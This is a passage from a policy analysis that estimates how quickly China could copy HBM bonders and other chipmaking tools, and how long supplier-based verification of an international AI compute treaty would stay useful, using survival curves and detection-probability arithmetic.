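| Gas centrifuges, Pakistan | Mid-1970s | 1978 | Early to mid-1980s, with foreign parts | General histories |
| WS-10 jet engine, China | Late 1980s | Early 2000s | Around 2010 | General histories |
| Hybrid bonder, Hanwha (never cut off) | Unknown | First delivery in January 2022 | None; second generation due for customer tests in 2026 | The Korea Herald |
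| Hybrid bonder, Hanmi (never cut off) | Unknown | Launch in 2020 | Target of 2029–2030 | ZDNet Korea |
| Bonders, China (not yet cut off) | Unknown | Several on offer by 2026 | Thermocompression in customer trials in November 2026; Naura claims volume orders for a hybrid bonder | 第一财经; Yicai Global |

### Testing the three-to-seven-year range

The working assumption counts from the cut-off of supply, and EUV is the only case in the table with a clean cut-off. The prototype arrived about five and a half years later, which is inside the range. The stricter standard is making chips with the tool, which China had still not done by July 2026, more than seven years after the cut-off. On the illustrative curve from the previous section, S(7) = 0.1, so a tool has a one-in-ten chance of going uncopied for seven years. That isn't enough to reject the curve, and an EUV machine is much harder to copy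 than a bonder.

The effort to copy EUV is also unfinished, so its total time is unknown. Averaging only completed cases leaves out the slowest ones and gives too short a time. The right entry for EUV is "more than seven years", which still helps in estimating the survival function.

Pakistan's experience with centrifuges suggests that copying can take less time. It needed two or three years to build a working machine and perhaps six to ten to reach production on a significant scale. China's WS-10 fighter engine took about twenty years, far outside the range, but a fighter engine has to be nearly as good as its rivals and must not fail in flight, whereas a covert memory plant can discard half the stacks it makes.

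Three to seven years is a defensible guess for a moderately complex tool if the copier starts with little at the cut-off. Chinese toolmakers would now start with more. According to Tom's Hardware, qualifying a new etching or deposition tool on a leading-edge production line normally takes 18 to 24 months. If the same holds for bonders and Quick Intelligent's trials began as late as November 2026, they would end between May and November 2028. The trials could fail, and qualification at a packaging company wouldn't prove that the machine can stack HBM. But replication could easily come before a cut-off in 2028 or later.

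A small change to the survival function takes this into account. Let q be the probability that the state already has an adequate domestic bonder on the day of the cut-off, and let S₀(t) be the curve for the case where it doesn't. Then

S(t) = (1 − q) × S₀(t).

If q, the probability that the supplier layer has already failed before the cut-off, is 0.4 and S₀ is the earlier curve, S(3) falls from 0.9 to 0.54 and S(5) from 0.5 to 0.3. The median replication time drops from five years to about three years and four months. If q is above 0.5, the median is zero. The value of 0.4 is only an illustration, but a value near zero is hard to defend while Chinese thermocompression bonders are in customer trials. Drafters who use three to seven years for bonders should therefore also allow for a substantial chance that the replication time is zero.

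### Why the record misleads

A list of famous controlled technologies will overstate how long an ordinary tool takes to copy, because governments restrict the tools that their rivals can't make, and those tools get written about. Nobody writes a history of how long China took to build a resist stripper, a machine that removes the light-sensitive coating after printing, although domestic suppliers now have more than 80% of that market. Missing failures bias the list in the other direction, because a company that quietly abandons a project leaves no date to record. For bonders, the bias towards hard machines is probably larger, since bonders have never been important enough to restrict.

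Secrecy makes copying look slower than it is. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the EUV prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, yet it was running for most of 2025 before Reuters reported it. Aishengna has no website and had disclosed nothing about its work when Reuters identified it, almost three years after its founding. Allen warns that his data on Chinese toolmakers leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may supply a secret network of chip plants. A bonder is much smaller than a lithography machine, so a working one could presumably stay hidden longer.

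Company announcements can make copying look faster than it is. If Naura's half-yearly report is right, its hybrid bonder passed verification within about six months of launch, a third of the low end of the usual qualification time. But Naura may have begun the trials well before the launch, or the client's requirements may have been less strict than a memory maker's. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a source with a claimed output of 15 watts in autumn 2026, but didn't switch it on. ASML's demonstration machines had roughly 10 watts in 2007, but Langdao seems to measure its power nearer the source, before losses on the way to the wafer.

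Estimates of Chinese companies' share of the lithography tools in use in China differ by more than a factor of three. CNews, relaying Taiwanese reports, gives 18%, while Tom's Hardware gives less than 5%. One count may include simpler machines that the other leaves out. It would be a serious mistake to read the higher figure as a sign of progress in advanced lithography.

The leading machines also keep improving while competitors copy them. When Aishengna delivers its first machines, they will still be far behind ASML's, and JP Morgan analysts noted in July 2026 that a handful of tools isn't high-volume manufacturing. A treaty violator doesn't need to match ASML, so estimates based on commercial catch-up overstate how long a violator would need, and they overstate it more as the leading machines improve.

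### Earlier forecasts and what happened

In September 2015 the Chinese government published a technical roadmap for its industrial policy, Made in China 2025. Its targets had deadlines, so they can now be read as forecasts. Allen lists the targets for chipmaking equipment. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell and published by CSIS, gives the target for chips.

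| Forecast or target | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 | 2015 | Production began in 2026, in very small numbers |
| Domestic production of EUV machines before 2030 | 2015 | One known prototype, no chips |
| 30% domestic share of tools for 20–14 nm processes before 2025 | 2015 | 35% of all tools in 2025, mostly for older processes |
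| 70% of China's chips made at home by the end of 2025 | 2014–2015 | About 30% |
| China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology | April 2025 | The prototype already existed when ASML's chief executive said this |

Shivakumar and colleagues count the 35% share of tools as beating the 30% target, but Allen says the target applied only to tools for 20–14 nm processes, so the comparison doesn't show whether China met it. The investment firm Bernstein concluded in September 2024 that China would probably beat the roadmap's goals for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. China did miss the goal for lithography.

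The government's dates for production were too early, by at least a year for DUV. ASML's chief executive may still be right about a machine that can manufacture chips, but a listener in April 2025 would not have guessed that a prototype was running. For treaty drafters, failing to anticipate a working prototype is a more dangerous mistake than expecting production too early, because a few bonders that work badly may be enough to break a treaty.

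These forecasts are few, and most come from a government with reasons to set ambitious targets, so they aren't enough to show that any group of analysts is reliable to within a few years. A range of three to seven years is narrower than this record supports.

### Whether cutting off supply speeds up copying

China can still buy bonders, so a government that wants to stop sales needs to know whether doing so would lead China to develop its own sooner. Analysts disagree about what effect the controls on other tools have had.

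Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers that subsidies had failed to win. The state had put an estimated $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, but domestic toolmakers held only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, because Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines. After chipmakers began to fear losing their suppliers, the domestic share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and it reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. The government also reportedly told companies to buy domestic equipment even where it was less advanced.

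The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix have tested AMEC's etchers for their Chinese plants for about two years, in case Washington restricts American machines or their repair, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Samsung denies it. If Reuters' sources are right, the controls gave AMEC a chance to prove its tools to two of the world's most demanding customers, although neither has decided to use them more widely.

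Allen replies that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before anyone restricted them. Its 2006 national plan and 2015 roadmap predate the modern controls, which began with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the restrictions, and its growth rate has slowed somewhat since 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the US had no controls on that equipment. He thinks technical complexity explains the difference between solar and chip equipment better than export policy does.

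He also describes the foreign help that the controls took away. Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. Equipment suppliers trained Chinese chipmakers, helped them fix production problems and sometimes did research for them under contract. Stockpiling foreign machines may also have hurt domestic toolmakers, since chipmakers with a stockpile have less need to buy Chinese machines.

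The jump in domestic market share is weaker evidence of faster copying than it looks. Allen's figure for 2023 is 9.6% by value, and Bernstein's is 15%. The 25% figure for 2024 comes from the Chinese industry association, which probably counts differently, so part of the increase may be an artefact. Because market share measures purchases, it also rises when a chipmaker switches to an etcher that AMEC has sold for years, even if no one has copied anything sooner.

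Buying more machines can lead to better ones, because toolmakers learn from production lines. In May 2026, SMIC's founder Richard Chang and AMEC's chief executive Gerald Yin together asked Chinese chipmakers on state television to run more trials of domestic equipment. Yin complained that customers still choose foreign tools out of habit. Years after the controls began, Chinese toolmakers evidently still want more trials than they get.

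Li (2026) reports in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* that Huawei backs key lithography suppliers and connects them with chipmakers, including SMIC. A company that needs chips as much as Huawei does can promise a toolmaker a production line as well as money, while a subsidy provides only money.

The two sides could both be partly right if a cut-off gives the copier customers but takes away parts and know-how. Its net effect would then depend on what the copier lacked. China's EUV project still struggles to match Western optics, and having more Chinese customers wouldn't improve its mirrors. CSET likewise expected Chinese toolmakers to have more money available than they could use well, and proposed controls on components instead.

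Chinese bonder makers seem to be in the opposite position. They have machines, but there is little evidence that these are used on HBM lines, and memory makers can buy from Hanmi instead. Ending Hanmi's sales would give CXMT a strong reason to accept a worse domestic bonder and help its maker improve it. A cut-off would probably shorten the replication time for bonders, unless the domestic machines depend on foreign parts that are cut off at the same time. Restrictions on other tools may already have had some effect. Hsiao reports that analysts think Chinese companies are turning to hybrid bonding because the controls leave them few other ways to improve their chips.

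The threat of a cut-off can be enough to make a company start replacing foreign technology. YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. Treaty talks could prompt CXMT to prepare in the same way.

### AI-assisted engineering

AI could shorten the work, but none of the accounts of these Chinese tools reports that it did. How much time it would save depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a bonder takes two years to design and two more to qualify. If AI makes the design work ten times faster but qualification still takes two years, the total falls from four years to 2.2, and it can't fall below two however fast design becomes.

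Chinese companies already have bonders in trials, so they may have little design time left to save. Testing whether a machine loses accuracy over a thousand hours of operation takes a thousand hours, or about six weeks, and engineers have to repeat the test after each important change. AI could still reduce the number of runs by finding the cause of a fault sooner. According to Yin, even new systems from the largest toolmakers typically need two to three years of tuning when they first enter a leading plant, which leaves plenty of room to shorten the process.

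AI's larger effect might be on know-how. One of Reuters' sources said the EUV prototype would have been impossible without the former ASML engineers. If an AI system could supply part of what such engineers know, a state would depend less on recruiting them, and copying would take less time than past cases suggest. It is uncertain how much of that knowledge is available in a form an AI system could learn from, since toolmakers keep most of it inside the company.

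## How a copied tool weakens verification

Once a state has copied the bonder, it can build bonders that inspectors don't know about, so counting the ones foreign suppliers sell is the first safeguard to fail. Those suppliers' refusal to sell can keep working for years longer if the state still depends on foreign tools to make the memory dies or processors that AI accelerators need.

### What denial, counting and observation lose

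Once a state has a domestic bonder, a foreign refusal to sell no longer stops it from expanding production and only forces it to use a worse machine. If 70% of eight-die stacks work when made on the foreign bonder and 20% when made on the domestic one, each good stack uses about 11 memory dies on the foreign machine and 40 on the domestic one. The extra 29 dies per stack matter only if dies are scarce. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM and the rest to ordinary memory. A government could order CXMT to switch more wafers to HBM, though HBM needs larger dies and extra tools.

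Older foreign machines reduce the effect of a refusal in the same way. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that controls restrict Hanmi's bonders for HBM3, which contradicts Zakaria. It adds that this matters little, because a memory maker can run older systems more slowly without raising its costs much.

One bonder can stack the memory for thousands of accelerators a year, so a count of bonders fails once a few undeclared machines are running, long before domestic bonders take a noticeable share of the market. Import figures also become ambiguous, because a drop in CXMT's orders from Hanmi could mean that it is making less HBM or that it has switched to domestic bonders.

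Observation by visiting engineers declines more slowly, one site at a time. Hanmi's engineers have no reason to service a Chinese bonder, but they may still notice one next to their own machines. A stacking line also needs equipment to thin the wafers and cut them into dies, and Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the Japanese company DISCO among the main suppliers of both. DISCO's engineers might visit a plant that has no foreign bonders. Politics can end such visits sooner than copying does. Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* reports that this happened with US toolmakers' staff at CXMT.

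### Declared and secret toolmakers

If a domestic toolmaker declares its factory, inspectors can count the bonders there, label each one and follow it to its buyer. This could replace most of what Hanmi's sales records provided. But the toolmaker answers to the government under inspection, so inspectors would need to check its records against what they see in the factory. For example, if each bonder has two bond heads and the factory receives 420 heads for 200 machines, inspectors would need to find out whether the other 20 are spares, rejects or parts of ten more bonders.

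The count would have to be very accurate. A 2% error at a factory that makes 200 bonders a year is four machines, and in the earlier example, three could be enough for 100,000 accelerators.

Inspectors can't count the bonders a secret toolmaker builds, so they would have to find the workshop through its engineers or its orders for parts, or find the bonders at the site that uses them. A declared factory can make this harder, since it gives the state a legitimate reason to train bonder engineers and to buy bond heads, a purchase that would otherwise look suspicious.

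Some features of China's industry would already complicate a count. Huawei created a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign chipmaking tools, and has itself bought more than $9 billion of tools to use and reverse-engineer, according to Patel and colleagues. This shows that a chip company can have its own toolmaker, though it isn't evidence of a secret bonder. Inspectors in China would also have more sites to cover, because Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building stacking capacity, whereas the Korean and American memory makers stack their own dies. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it, as Tom's Hardware noted in November 2026.

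### Why one copied tool does not open the whole chain

Besides bonders, a state needs memory dies, base dies, filling material and processors. Zakaria examines how far China could get with each part of the stack under the export controls of late 2025:

- CXMT could already make memory dies good enough for HBM3, and could probably reach those for HBM4 without EUV lithography.
- Chinese etching tools from AMEC and Naura seem adequate for the vertical connections through the dies.
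- A base die made with a memory process would do for HBM4, at a cost of about 10% of the bandwidth. Later generations need a more advanced logic process.
- SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese company Namics for its moulding compound. CXMT may have a Chinese supplier, but this is unconfirmed, and the two would probably need years of joint work to reach a high yield.

The worst obstacles on this list come after HBM4, which a treaty violator doesn't need. But CXMT makes its dies largely with foreign machines, including stockpiled ASML immersion lithography machines, so China hasn't replicated this link.

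The time at which denial stops working follows from two facts. The state needs every link in a production route, so the slowest link determines when that route opens. And it can choose among routes, so it will use whichever opens first. If T_i is the replication time of link i, measured from the same starting date for all links, denial ends at

T(denial) = min over routes r of [ max over links i in r of T_i ].

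Suppose a state needs three years to replicate bonders, four to replicate memory dies and five to replicate base dies. It can't make a stack without foreign help until it has all three, so denial by this route lasts five years. But a count of foreign bonders is complete for only three years, because after that the state can build its own. For the next two years, it could secretly use its own bonders to stack dies diverted from declared production, and the count wouldn't reveal it.

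Hybrid bonding adds a second route, but it wouldn't shorten the state's five-year wait. If a hybrid bonder takes seven years, the state can already use thermocompression after five. Even if it takes only two, the state still has to wait five years for the base dies. The faster case is worth considering because toolmakers may get orders for hybrid bonders that have nothing to do with HBM. According to Epoch AI, Huawei also plans to use hybrid bonding to stack processor dies, in phone chips from 2026 and in Ascend accelerators from 2030.

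If accelerators could use ordinary, unstacked memory, the state would need only the memory dies, and denial would end after four years.

| Route | Bonder | Memory dies | Base dies | Route opens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM with thermocompression | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| HBM with hybrid bonding | 7 years | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Ordinary memory, no stacking | Not needed | 4 years | Not needed | 4 years |

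Huawei may already be using this third route. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million accelerators Huawei will make in 2026 will be Ascend 950PRs, which it thinks probably use memory similar to the kind in phones. It infers the memory type partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that a card built on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. If Epoch AI is right, inspectors would learn nothing about half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators by counting bonders. The drawback for Huawei is that the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, though it has as much memory.

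The table leaves out processors, which all three routes need. If processors took eight years to replicate, denial would last eight years whichever route the state chose. Denying a link that every route shares is therefore more useful than denying a bonder, which the state might be able to do without.

Replication times are uncertain, and progress on one link may be correlated with progress on the others. Suppose each of the three links on the thermocompression route has a 50% chance of being copied within five years. If the chances are independent, the route has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of being open by then. If either all three links are copied or none are, the chance is 50%. The real chance is probably in between, because the same government funds all of the work and some toolmakers cover several steps. Naura makes both etching tools and a hybrid bonder. Drafters who multiply the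 probabilities as if the links were independent will overestimate how long denial lasts.

### What stockpiles change

A state could also fill a missing link with parts or tools it bought before the treaty, though the analysis so far assumes it has none. A hidden store of base dies would shorten denial on the thermocompression route from five years to only four, because memory dies wouldn't be available until then. Hidden foreign bonders wouldn't shorten it, since base dies would still be the slowest link, but they would make the count of bonders wrong from the first day. Finished stacks are the most useful to hoard because they replace the bonders, the memory dies and the base dies.

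Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million, of the roughly 13 million HBM stacks that China bought before the US controls took effect. Each Ascend 910B uses four stacks and each 910C uses eight. If one in five packaged accelerators failed, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up those stacks during 2026.

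This stockpile is therefore unlikely to matter much to a treaty that starts later. But a million stacks, less than 8% of what China bought, would be enough to make 100,000 Ascend 910Cs at the same packaging yield. A state that expected a treaty could set aside that many without disrupting its industry, and stacks are far easier to hide than the plant that made them.

Some foreign memory still reaches Chinese companies. Wang and colleagues believe that these companies continue to obtain HBM3 through offices and partners in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules, and the buyers remove the memory and put it on Chinese processors. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM will supply 80,000 Ascend accelerators in 2026. It bases the estimate on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

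Stocks of equipment are harder to measure. CXMT may have enough tools to last through 2026 or 2027, but nobody seems to have published a count of the bonders in China. The best indication for hybrid bonders is China's share of sales at the Dutch supplier Besi, which rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. That figure covers all of Besi's products, so it shows only that Chinese buyers are spending more on packaging equipment.

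Equipment matters more to a treaty than memory does because production doesn't use it up in the same way. Each memory stack goes into one accelerator, while a bonder bought in 2026 might still be placing dies in the 2030s if someone can keep it running. The same is true of the machines that make processors. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues expected these to run out by mid-2026. They also expected SMIC to make enough replacements, using foreign lithography machines that China already owns. Denying China more of these machines may therefore slow the growth of its processor production but not stop existing production.

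### How much HBM China makes

Estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 differ widely, and one of them contains an apparent error. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million dies, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of them work after packaging. The arithmetic works only if "dies" means stacks:

7,000,000 × 0.7 / 8 = 612,500.

AI Frontiers probably meant 7 million stacks, not dies, because 7 million dies would make only 875,000 stacks of eight, enough for about 77,000 working accelerators. Seven million stacks would be 3.5 times the roughly 2 million that Patel and colleagues forecast. AI Frontiers calls its estimate highly uncertain and doesn't explain the difference.

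| Source | Chinese HBM in 2026 | Accelerators it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million stacks | 250,000–300,000, with eight stacks each |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 7 million "dies", probably stacks | About 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI | About 1 million stacks for Huawei | 240,000, with four stacks each |

The lowest estimate in the table counts only Huawei's share, which Epoch AI puts at three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's much smaller output. Including other Chinese buyers would raise the estimate to about 1.2 million stacks. The estimate isn't independent of Patel and Wang's work, because it starts from wafer figures by their firm, SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI adjusts for production growth during the year and a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, which together cut the estimate to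 a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Even the low estimates may be too high. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still ordering HBM3 materials and parts in sample quantities, and quoted an industry source who doubted that volume production would start that year. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, though a new CXMT plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging it was due by the end of 2026.

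The ZDNet Korea report also shows that materials suppliers can reveal roughly how much a plant produces. If CXMT had been stacking memory in volume with bonders nobody knew about, it would still have needed more moulding compound.

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. They assume that the government will push CXMT towards HBM, although ordinary memory is currently more profitable. CXMT doesn't mention HBM in the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing.

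How far China lags depends on what one measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, CXMT began making HBM2 in 2024, eight years after South Korean companies first made comparable memory. For HBM3E, it was about two years behind SK Hynix and Samsung, which started in 2024. That gap is shorter than the overall lag of three to five years. But in Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, an analyst at Counterpoint Research called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale". Wang had put the lag at six to eight years in December 2024 and cut his estimate to three or four by April 2025. China can't have caught up that much in four months, so much of the change must reflect how little outsiders knew.

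### Old memory and low yields

These figures are for memory, not bonders, but they suggest what to expect once a state relies on its own tools. Production would probably start with older memory and a lot of waste, and improve over several years. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delay to CXMT's HBM3 partly to technical problems and partly to requirements to use domestic suppliers. It also reports that JHICC, another Chinese memory maker, is aiming for the older HBM2 with mature processes. A state that replaces foreign tools early may therefore lose output at first.

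Under Wang and colleagues' assumptions, CXMT loses most of its HBM3 dies before stacking, although they call stacking its main obstacle. They assume that 35% of the dies pass testing before stacking and that 70% of the output survives the later steps, for an overall yield of about 25%. Of every 100 dies, 65 fail before they reach a bonder and only about ten afterwards. The 70% column of the earlier table therefore gives a more realistic estimate of how many bonders a violation takes than the 20% column does. Stacking could become the main problem with taller stacks, where errors accumulate further.

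Low yields also make it easier for a declared plant to hide good memory. Suppose a plant starts enough dies for 4 million stacks and declares that 25% of them ended up in working stacks. If the true figure is 26%, it has 40,000 undeclared stacks, enough for 10,000 accelerators with four stacks each. Outside estimates of CXMT's yield are far too rough to reveal a difference of one percentage point, so inspectors would have to examine the rejects.

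Whether inferior memory is enough depends on the size of the violation. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has four stacks of memory and performs about 10^15 operations a second in low-precision arithmetic, half as many as an H100. At 40% of that speed, a thousand of them would reach the 10^24 training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in 29 days. Those thousand chips need 4,000 working stacks. If each stack has eight dies and only one stack in five works, the state has to place 160,000 dies. One bonder placing 100 dies an hour could do this in 1,600 hours, just over two months of continuous running.

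Older generations of HBM would be enough for this. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* argues that CXMT's ability to make usable HBM at all matters more than which generation it makes. Huawei's 910C still uses HBM2E, two generations behind HBM3E. Unstacked memory is a worse substitute. Its slowness matters little in work that does many calculations on each piece of data, but it slows text generation, which has to read the whole model repeatedly. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for modern reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates a lot of text.

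Having the accelerators also doesn't guarantee a successful training run. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, it couldn't complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A state with similar problems might get much less than 40% of the theoretical speed. At 10%, the thousand accelerators would need almost four months, which is still quick enough for a secret program.

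Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. A state could not secretly match the rest of the world's computing power for years after copying the bonder, and it would have to divert nearly everything it made to do so. But it could exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites by diverting less than one accelerator in 50,000.

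## What a layer that lasts three to seven years is worth

A treaty gets less use out of the supplier layer than the replication time suggests, because the layer takes time to build. South Korea and the other supplier states have to agree to it, toolmakers have to start reporting, and inspectors have to trace the bonders already sold. Let T be the replication time and s the set-up time, both counted from the day unrestricted sales of bonders end. The layer's expected useful life is then

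E[max(T − s, 0)].

If the state copies the bonder before the layer is ready, the useful life is zero.

Suppose T is equally likely to fall anywhere between three and seven years, ignoring the 10% chance that the earlier curve left on each side of that range. The average T is five years, so if set-up takes two years, the layer is useful for three years on average. If set-up takes four years, the state has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Otherwise the layer lasts 1.5 years on average, so its expected useful life is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 years. The last column of the table allows for a 40% chance that the state already has an adequate bonder when sales end, the value of q used earlier.

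| Set-up time | Useful life | Useful life if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |

Each year of delay during the first three years removes a full year of use. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register their large clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. An inventory of bonders done that quickly would leave most of the replication time usable, but nobody has shown that it is possible, and the rules for reporting and servicing could take much longer to negotiate.

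### What supplier evidence adds to detection

The supplier layer's useful years matter only if inspectors catch more violations during them. Suppose the other layers give inspectors a 60% chance of catching a violation in any year, and evidence from suppliers independently gives them a 50% chance. The probability that inspectors miss the violation both ways is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the supplier layer raises the annual chance of detection from 60% to 80% while it lasts.

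A two-year violation escapes detection with probability 0.2² = 0.04 while the layer lasts and 0.4² = 0.16 afterwards. If the layer fails halfway through the violation, the probability is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well any of the layers would work.

If an 84% chance of being caught doesn't deter a state, a 96% chance may not either. The supplier layer makes a bigger difference when the other layers are weak. If they catch only 20% of violations a year, supplier evidence cuts the chance that a violation goes undetected for two years from 64% to 16%. If they catch 90%, it cuts that chance from 1% to 0.25%. Supplier evidence is therefore most valuable against small sites, which satellites and power monitoring are likely to miss.

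The state also chooses when to cheat and, unlike the inspectors, it knows whether its own bonder works. A patient state would wait until it no longer needed foreign suppliers, so the 16% figure would apply to it rather than the 4% figure. The layer would delay such a state's violation without making it easier to catch. That delay can still be worth a lot if the treaty's purpose is to gain time.

### What changes if the layers are not independent

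A state that hides its bonders well will probably hide its data center well too. The same security service guards both, and the same defector might reveal both. Supplier evidence would then tend to miss the same violations as the other layers.

Suppose half of all violations are careful and half are careless. The other layers catch 30% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones each year, so their average is still 60%. Supplier evidence catches 20% and 80%, so its average is still 50%. A careful violation goes undetected for two years with probability (0.7 × 0.8)² = 0.31, and a careless one with probability (0.1 × 0.2)² = 0.0004. The average is about 16%, four times the figure for independent layers with the same average detection rates.

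| Assumption | Caught within a year | Two-year escape with supplier layer | Two-year escape without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations equally hard to find, layers independent | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Half careful, half careless; supplier evidence works equally well on both | 80% | 6% | 25% |
| Half careful, half careless; supplier evidence also weaker on careful ones | 71% | 16% | 25% |
| Supplier evidence reveals only what other layers would find anyway | 60% | 16% | 16% |

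One layer can also make another more effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that satellite images and open sources are especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could likewise use an unexplained order for bonder parts to decide where to look. But if they come to rely on such leads, their other work suffers when the leads stop. If the other layers' detection rate dropped from 60% to 50% a year, the chance of a violation going undetected for two years after the equipment layer failed would be 25% rather than 16%.

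### The cost of false assurance

If a state copies the bonder in secret, suppliers' reports may look unchanged. Inspectors who don't know about the copy will still believe they would catch 80% of violations a year, when the true figure is 60%.

The error is small at first. If inspectors start with a 10% estimate of the probability that the state is cheating, they would lower it after two years without a detection to 0.1 × 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9), or about 0.4%. If the layer had already failed, the correct estimate would be about 1.7%. Both numbers are low, and the difference might not matter if nobody acted on it.

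It matters much more if the treaty body cuts back its other inspections because the supplier layer seems to be working. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can reduce its inspections at some facilities once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

Suppose the treaty body saves money by letting the other layers' detection rate fall from 60% to 40% a year. With supplier evidence, inspectors still catch 70% of violations a year, so a two-year violation goes undetected with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If the supplier layer then fails without anyone noticing, that probability rises to 0.6² = 0.36. It would have been 0.4² = 0.16 if the treaty had never had a supplier layer and had kept the other layers at 60%.

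The layer then does more good than harm only if it is still working in at least 74% of the cases in which a violation occurs, because

0.74 × 0.09 + 0.26 × 0.36 ≈ 0.16.

If violations are equally likely to start at any time, inspectors have to notice the layer's failure within about a third of its useful life. That is about one year for a layer with three useful years, and less than five months for a layer with 1.1. Inspectors have even less time if a state waits for the layer to fail before it starts a violation.

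Chip smuggling shows how hard it is to tell how much gets past a control. Epoch AI counts allegations of diverted or missing chips that total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, but Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly higher because much smuggling probably goes undetected. There are far fewer bonders than chips, so they should be easier to count, but overlooking one bonder does much more harm than overlooking one chip.

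### How the layer's life compares with other time spans

Three useful years is short compared with the treaties people have proposed. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplier layer with three useful years would cover less than a third of that delay. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, add that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to make such systems safe.

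The service life of chips determines how long the benefit continues after the layer fails. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, whereas equipment can keep producing chips for many. Suppose chips last five years and a state could secretly make 10,000 a year. Without the supplier layer, its hidden stock would grow to 50,000 and stay there. If the layer prevents production for the first three years, the state is 30,000 chips behind when the layer fails and stays that far behind for another two years. The gap then closes over the next three years, as the chips the state would have made while the layer held would have worn out. By year eight, its stock is the same as if the layer had never existed.

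At first, chips hidden before the treaty would be a bigger concern than new production. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000. A site making 10,000 a year would need thirty years to match that. New production would become the main concern only as the hidden chips wore out, and the supplier layer may have failed by then. However, chips may have short lives partly because owners replace them with better ones, and a violator who couldn't buy better ones could run the old ones for longer.

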